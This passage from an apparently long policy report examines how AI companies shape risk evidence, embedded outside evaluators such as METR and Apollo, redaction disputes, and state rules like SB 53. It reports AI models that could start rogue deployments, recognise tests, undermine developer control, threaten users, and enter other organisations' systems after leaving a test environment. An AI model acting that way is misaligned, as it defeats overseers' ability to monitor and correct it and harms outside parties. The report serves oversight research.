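(Three of these differences could easily be chance: the trade associations' figure for research, and the government bodies' and universities' figures for legal sources.)

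Of the research articles that businesses cited, 16 per cent were their own, compared with 40 per cent for universities. But when businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

The two studies appear to conflict because they measured different things. Suppose an AI company submits a ten-page comment that cites four websites, its trade association submits another that cites a dozen laws, and its chief executive has dinner with the official in charge. Tran and colleagues would record a company that cites little, while Birhane and colleagues would record a private meeting if a journalist had heard about the dinner. Journalists also look for unusual or troubling conduct, whereas a collection of public comments includes the routine ones.

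Tran's data on trade associations support this explanation, since the associations cited far more law than the firms they often represent. The business category also includes many companies that commented but don't develop AI. Counting citations also misses some of what companies tell officials. Tran and colleagues removed reports attached to comments, so a study that a developer submitted as an appendix would not be counted. A company can also describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and an official may have no other source on the subject.

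Public comments may be one of the less important ways to influence AI policy. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts about how the industry influences policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and 9 mentioned managing information. These are opinions, but they fit the history of tobacco, where the industry gained much of its influence by choosing which questions researchers studied.

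### Which way the evidence leans

Lead, tobacco and PFAS companies told the public that their products were safer than the evidence suggested. Some critics expect AI companies to do the same. Hiscott argues that developers have become secretive about their safety research and, like cigarette makers, have a financial reason not to look for harm or report it. The accounts of OpenAI's economic research and Google's paper reviews fit this view, but the two companies' files, unlike the tobacco companies', are not public.

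But several AI executives have warned that their technology could kill everyone, whereas cigarette companies did not advertise the dangers of their product. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, believes the warnings divert attention from problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, which worried European politicians negotiating the AI Act in early 2023. Elon Musk and others then signed a call for a pause in training new models, but none of the executives who signed it paused. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated an extinction warning from a letter signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hiscott mentions a related suspicion, that executives exaggerate the danger so that governments will turn to them as the only people able to control it.

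Kayser-Bril infers the motive from the timing and from who benefited. He has no document like the tobacco memo about doubt, and he thinks a secret plan unlikely. The timing also has an innocent explanation, because ChatGPT had come out only a few months earlier and had surprised many researchers.

The idea that AI could cause human extinction started outside the companies. Strauss and colleagues, who are critical of it, trace it to writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2002 and Nick Bostrom in 2014, before OpenAI existed. The signatories of the extinction letter included Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, put at least a 10 per cent chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction.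 It is therefore implausible that executives invented the concern to avoid regulation, although none of this proves that the danger is real, and some of the researchers surveyed work for AI companies.

A sincere concern can still receive more attention because it suits someone with money. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research reports that funding is moving towards speculative future threats and away from present harms such as disinformation and biased decisions. It also reports that many of the remaining funders have close connections to Silicon Valley. If so, this could be industrial selection. But the Coalition's members compete for the same funding, so its account needs checking against actual grants.

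AI companies also publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic's researchers have studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. Anthropic has also reported that people used its models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts. Cigarette companies published very little of this kind about their own brands.

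Such openness may still be selective. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies report mostly on malicious users and pay little attention to harms caused by the pursuit of profit, such as a chatbot designed to keep people talking. Companies that report criminal misuse also show that they are on guard, and reporting dangerous capabilities shows that their models are capable.

Critics who say AI companies play down harm and critics who say they exaggerate it could both be right, about different risks. A developer facing lawsuits over users' suicides has an obvious reason to be careful about what it publishes about them, while nobody can sue it over a catastrophe that has not happened. The evidence that companies withhold information about present use is fairly strong, because it is easy to verify that usage data are missing. The evidence that they deliberately inflate catastrophic risk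 is much weaker and rests mostly on who would gain from it.

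## Outside evaluators working within AI companies

Companies can also let outsiders examine evidence that the public cannot see. Until recently, outside testers usually had a short time with a finished model just before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents such tests as a way to check a developer's safety claims and guard against blind spots.

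METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, still did some of its work this way in 2026. In a summary of its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) reports that it had ten business days to run its own tests. It relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR took no payment. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then edit, and approved the final text.

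Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the finished model is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks could arise then. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And some models can tell when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave outside it.

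An embedded evaluator works within the company, with access to its internal systems, records and staff. METR moved towards this arrangement with a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

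The four companies had no right to approve that report, although some had held that right under earlier agreements. But METR let any company leave the pilot silently before agreeing to the release of its information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors. On 12 September Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

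On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on what such promises should include. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
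2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
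4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess the company's risks, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which METR had already used for its pilot. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes its main terms on independence. The company must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake the company's competitors hold in it. A checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

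### The agreements at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic is paying Faculty and acknowledged in its announcement that this is not how evaluation should work. The letter's first condition allows a fee that does not depend on the findings. The ban on other significant business is harder to satisfy, because Accenture and Anthropic have had a commercial partnership since at least December 2025.

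On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work in its offices, with company equipment and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the METR employees' risk analysis but can require some redactions.

Unlike Faculty, METR pays for its work with donations. AI companies give it model access and free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using a model.

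### The agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). It presented this as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger promise of September.

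The four agreements differ considerably. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems fair, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Transluce has said that it had less access than an employee would.

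Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its staff are to spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. The staff are examining whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

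Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for three weeks in August, and no surviving log shows the failure. If OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant to Apollo's conclusions. Readers would learn that Apollo's evidence has a gap, but not that the monitoring had failed. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for requiring confirmation, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But much of the value of working inside a company comes from hearing things that nobody has written down.

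Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI has dismissed three researchers accused of sharing information with METR, though the researchers deny misconduct. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but none of its five conditions protects the staff who speak to them.

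By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could write an accurate report on that part and still be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models work against their developers. Apollo had secured the right to discuss the pilot's limits in public, so outsiders at least heard about the dispute during the pilot.

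The table compares three arrangements with the Forum's conditions.

| | Forum's letter | METR at four companies, early 2026 | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Evaluator has full editorial control | METR designed the exercise | METR controlled methods and conclusions | Four topics set in advance, scope in dispute |
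| Payment | None that depends on findings | Donations, plus tokens from companies | Donations, plus tokens from Anthropic | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| Access | Equal to senior risk staff | Best internal models, non-public information | Internal data and interviews, no use of unreleased models | Selected models, training records and staff |
| What the company may redact | Only sensitive material, for a limited time | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable |
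| Disclosure of redactions | Terms and access are public | Only if METR thought them highly relevant | Yes, with their effect on findings | Yes, with their effect on conclusions |

Evaluators' right to disclose redactions improved during 2026. But neither METR's statement about redactions at Anthropic nor Apollo's summary of its terms mentions a deadline for the company to release what it withheld.

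### The dispute over publication

Companies were negotiating for more control in private than their leaders had suggested in public. In September Amodei promised evaluators the freedom to release their key conclusions unedited, and OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later. But on 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks, that until at least 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over what evaluators published. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

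According to Stan's account of the Reuters story, Anthropic said the story did not apply to all its work with evaluators, and that those it had worked with before decide their own methods and findings, and what to publish. But when a firm is new to its models, Anthropic keeps the right to review and approve the firm's reports for a time. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details, and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

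Anthropic's right to approve a new firm's report resembles the right that Ethyl obtained over the Bureau of Mines study in 1924. Anthropic's sign-off might prevent honest mistakes by people who do not yet understand the models, but a company can correct mistakes without a veto by commenting on a draft, as happened in METR's pilot.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator who works at two of them could accidentally carry a valuable training method from one to the other. One idea under discussion was to ban evaluators from working at two companies at once. This would protect secrets, but it would also stop one team from comparing companies firsthand. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

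### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest test of these arrangements so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than anyone can check the results.

METR's assessment lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed roughly 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Because the broader access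 announced on 15 October overlapped with only the last two weeks, the assessment mainly tests the earlier, narrower terms.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains the calculation. METR used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

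The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which would mean that progress without AI's help was about 1.2 times the old rate. This estimate is much less certain than the overall figure. One employee said people now tried many more ideas, each of which used to take a day or two to implement, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This figure is a poor guide to how quickly the models improve, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the result.

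### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

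Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a competitor could use a description of how AI speeds up research. But redactions made in good faith can still skew what the public sees. The facts most useful to a competitor are probably about methods that work very well, and these facts are also likely to be the best evidence that research has sped up. If so, the evidence left in the report makes the speed-up look weaker than it did to METR. A time limit on redactions would help, since a training trick that is valuable in November may be common knowledge two years later.

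### The August risk report

METR also reviewed the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and found that the company had understated the acceleration. Anthropic had written that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could access, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic wrote there that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

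The public sentence may have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to tell those numbers apart. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The number two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered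 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

An outside tester with access only to the finished model could not have found this problem, because it lay in the difference between two versions of a company document. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR the private version.

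### Are these evaluators independent?

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of industry ties in social media research, has made the most detailed case against the Forum's claim to independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which in turn support many of the evaluators. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. (He used AI extensively to draw up his map of these connections, so anyone relying on a particular link should check it.)

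Bak-Coleman criticises the AEF-1 standard because its checklist covers people who currently work for the company but not those who recently left or hope to join soon. Scientific journals usually ask about ties from the past few years. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet METR could accurately answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team, joined METR and worked on the pilot that assessed OpenAI, but the pilot's checklist did not mention his recent job. Given his complaints about OpenAI, any bias could just as easily have been against the company.

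AEF-1 also does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Readers would want to know whether Anthropic still owns a share, though the investment does not show that it controls Goodfire.

Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. METR's account of its pilot is good evidence for this worry. METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the option of silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main question. Most careful researchers would omit such a claim anyway, but METR was under pressure when it made the decision.

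Gyges adds that METR has social ties to AI company staff and shares a research centre with some of them. He also rejects Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors because supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

These objections show that METR has reasons to be lenient, but they don't show that it has been lenient. It has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was too small.

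METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled is weaker evidence of independence than the criticism of the August report. The finding was awkward for Anthropic's safety policy, but the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly. The criticism was that Anthropic had told the public too little, and the company gained nothing obvious from it.

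Because donors fund METR, Anthropic cannot cut its budget after a harsh report, as a fee-paying client could. Anthropic can still end METR's access, and METR has not yet published a finding that would force Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model.

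## Rules that could keep AI risk evidence independent

Governments could require AI companies to give access like METR's, and could write other rules to obtain evidence from them. But some researchers and politicians think lawmakers should have good evidence of a danger before they regulate it.

### Should governments wait for evidence?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors made a similar case that year. They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard", though they did not oppose regulation. They wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do without it. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, but a search engine finds the same instructions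 in a minute, restricting the chatbot has drawbacks and protects hardly anyone.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is already skewed, so a high standard of evidence will systematically miss some risks. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Some harms are also hard to measure, and there is little evidence of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions and exploded on its tenth. Even if the risk had been one in ten on every flight, there would have been a 39 per cent chance of nine successes (0.9⁹).

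Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including government registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments and incident reports.

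The two sides agree on much. Bommasani's group had also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do about them. By 2025 Bommasani and colleagues were urging governments to make large developers disclose more and to protect outside testers. They had also begun to list their ties to AI companies, after Casper and colleagues complained that five of the original 17 authors had not disclosed theirs. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how much proof a government needs before it bans or blocks something.

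Casper and colleagues are right that waiting for evidence makes little sense when companies hold it and nobody can make them share it. But they underestimate the harm process rules can do. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is fair for a registration form, but the Information Quality Act is also a process rule, and companies used it to slow regulators down. Most of the 15 rules would also have developers write the documents themselves, which would add more evidence without making it independent.

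### The rules as of December 2026

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows that the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording. New York's governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

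Both laws could be short-lived. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets the legal duties, and developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code asks developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. In February 2025, before the code was finished, Casper and colleagues judged that the EU had fully adopted 9 of their 15 rules and partly adopted another 5, including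 independent risk assessments, while the United States had fully adopted one.

The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, creates no legal duties. It has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

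Lawmakers who want independent evidence have at least nine kinds of rule to choose from.

| Rule | Stage it protects | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Levy or pooled fund | Choice of question, funding | Italy's levy on drug promotion |
| Evaluators assigned by a third party | Study design, interpretation | Health Effects Institute |
| Registration of evaluations | Publication, submission to the regulator | EU notification of food-safety studies |
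| Legal protection for outside testing | Access to the product | Protection for computer security research |
| Researcher access to usage data | Access to data | Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act |
| Reporting duty | Submission to the regulator | US Toxic Substances Control Act |
| Whistleblower protection | Publication, submission to the regulator | General employment law |
| Preservation of records | Recording of data | Good Laboratory Practice |
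| Burden of proof on the developer | Every stage, because missing evidence counts against the seller | EU pesticide approval |

### Paying and choosing the evaluators

A research levy lets someone other than the company decide what to study. The law would have to set the rate, specify who awards the money and define which revenue the levy covers. Google earns most of its income from advertising, so a levy on all its revenue would mainly tax advertising. A levy on AI revenue would let Google decide how much of its search income to attribute to AI.

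New York's RAISE Act already does a modest version of this by charging large developers "pro rata shares" of the state's cost of administering the Act. The money pays officials to receive and review reports, but the Act does not require them to commission studies. Extending the charge to cover research would be fairly simple in principle.

Political control is the biggest weakness of a public fund. Italy's government suspended its programme for years, and an American administration that disliked a finding could do the same. Fixed terms for the fund's board and a reserve worth a year or two of grants would make this harder, but a legislature could still abolish the fund.

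Independent funding is less useful if companies still choose their evaluators. If four out of five honest evaluators would call a model's safeguards inadequate, a company that knows their methods can always hire the one who would call them adequate. This is another example of industrial selection, and it requires no pressure on anyone. If an official instead chose the evaluator by lot, the company would face an 80 per cent chance of an unfavourable report.

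The Accord leaves companies to hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she could gain from stricter standards, but the question is a good one. Under the Accord, the auditor also assesses whether the company's controls work. An auditor could confirm that every control works as intended even if none deals with the main danger.

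A rule for assigning evaluators would need a list of qualified evaluators, a fixed fee and a definition of which ties to the company or its rivals are too close. Companies will reasonably worry that an assigned evaluator might pass secrets to a competitor, so they should be allowed a limited number of objections to particular evaluators, each with a stated reason. The shortage of experts is harder to solve, because strict rules on recent employment could exclude most of the people who understand the models.

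### Registering evaluations

A developer that tests a model in several ways can publish only the most reassuring result. A register of tests would show how many the developer ran, as trial registers do for drugs.

Neither state law requires one. Both require large developers to publish summaries only of risk assessments "conducted pursuant to" their own safety frameworks, so developers can leave out an alarming test done outside the framework.

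The difficult part is deciding which tests to register, because developers run so many. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for a single model, and developers also run automated tests throughout training. A workable rule might cover only tests that inform a decision to release a model or use it widely inside the company. Each entry would give the model version, the method, the number of attempts and the result that would count as dangerous. Any outside contractor that runs a test should have to register it too, as with European food studies.

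Developers would object that registration causes delay, since a researcher who notices strange behaviour wants to investigate it the same day. The rule could allow exploratory tests without prior notice, provided the developer registers them within a few days. Entries about unreleased models could stay sealed until release to protect trade secrets, but models that the company never releases would need a separate deadline.

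### Outside testing and usage data

Many developers' terms of service forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, but researchers have to do this to test whether the safeguards work. A developer can close these researchers' accounts or sue them. A safe harbour would protect researchers from both if they follow set rules, such as leaving other people's data alone and telling the developer about a flaw before publishing it. Casper and colleagues would only require developers to document whether they offer such protection, and neither state law provides it.

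Criminals could claim to be researchers, and even an honest paper could teach people how to misuse a model. The law could require researchers to register with a university or public agency first, but that would exclude amateurs, who may find flaws that professionals miss. A better compromise might protect anyone who reports a flaw privately and require registration only for large-scale testing of the most dangerous abilities.

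Researchers also need usage records. The law would have to specify who approves projects, where researchers may view the data and how someone checks that the data are complete. Facebook, for example, gave academics incomplete data.

Privacy is a stronger objection to giving researchers access to chatbot conversations than it was to giving them social media data, because people tell chatbots things they would not post. Researchers could work on a secure system and take away only totals, or send their analysis to the company to run while an independent technician watches. Both options are slow, and neither removes the privacy risk entirely.

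The state laws would not help much with this kind of harm. They define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that made thousands of users slightly more depressed would not meet the definition.

### Reporting and whistleblowing

California gives developers 15 days after "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours, which can start when a developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This standard makes it harder to delay a report by leaving an internal investigation unfinished. Both states set a 24-hour limit if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

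California's definition of an incident is narrow. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. Unless one of them involved this kind of deception, Anthropic could probably have withheld them without breaking California's incident rule. The duty DuPont failed to meet was broader, because it covered information about a risk before anyone was known to have been harmed.

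A better rule would cover near misses and test results that reasonably suggest a serious danger. Officials might then receive too many trivial reports, and companies would have another reason not to look for problems. Ezell and Bucknall include "mandating experimentation" among seven kinds of policy that could help. If developers must run certain tests, they cannot avoid a duty to report by choosing not to look.

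California and New York both require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. A developer can set another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the state has to agree to it. Both laws exempt these summaries and incident reports from public-records requests. The public will get an anonymised annual report on incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Officials will therefore know more, but independent scientists will have little to analyse.

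The fines are also small. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation in either state, or up to $3 million for later violations in New York. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a first fine would cost even the smallest of these companies less than a day's revenue.

Employees may know about a problem that their company has not reported. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities or their managers about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer, which holds the personnel files, must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

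The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the general law leaves out contractors, though AI companies often use them to test safety. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's.

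SB 53 also leaves outside evaluators off the list of people to whom employees can safely report concerns. An employee who warned METR about a failed monitoring system would not be protected, even if METR's staff worked in the same building. Companies would say that a wider list invites leaks of trade secrets, but evaluators who have already signed confidentiality agreements could be added with little extra risk.

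### Keeping records and shifting the burden of proof

When developers redact documents that SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires them to publish, they must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the removed information for five years. They have no such duty for material they leave out of a summary. Five years is also short, given that outsiders took 11 years or more to learn of seven of the eight PFAS findings compared earlier. A stronger rule would make developers keep test logs, drafts of risk reports and the instructions given to evaluators for, say, 20 years after withdrawing a model. Users' conversations would need a shorter limit to protect privacy.

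The main difficulty is that a company's records can be used against it in lawsuits. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company. If companies must keep everything, their staff may write less down. Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to document risks, and let courts compare one developer's records with those of its peers. Ezell and Bucknall list "expanding legal privileges" as an option, presumably so that companies can investigate dangers without creating evidence for people who sue them. Tobacco lawyers used privilege to hide research, so no new privilege should let companies withhold evidence from regulators.

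Lawmakers could go further and make developers show that a model is safe enough before they release it. New York's law works partly like a permit, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not safety.

A real permit would need a definition of "safe enough", and even a lenient one would require many tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model does something dangerous in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a product with 800 million weekly users could still fail 80,000 times a week if each person used it once. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test.

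Permits would cause delay, and large companies could afford them more easily than small ones. The developer would still supply most of the evidence, as pesticide companies do. A narrower rule could shift the burden of proof to developers only where evidence is missing. If a developer refuses to run a required test or withholds the logs, the regulator could assume that the result was bad. Companies would then gain much less from leaving risks untested.

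### What a levy could pay for

Suppose, for illustration, that the developers covered by a levy have a combined revenue of $100 billion a year and pay 0.1 per cent of it, or $100 million, and that a tenth of that is spent on administration.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work. At $400,000 a year per person, that is about $200,000. An assessment that also tried out unreleased models, with its own computing power and security, would cost far more, so allow $2 million. The fund could then pay for

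$100 billion × 0.001 × 0.9 ÷ $2 million = 45 assessments a year.

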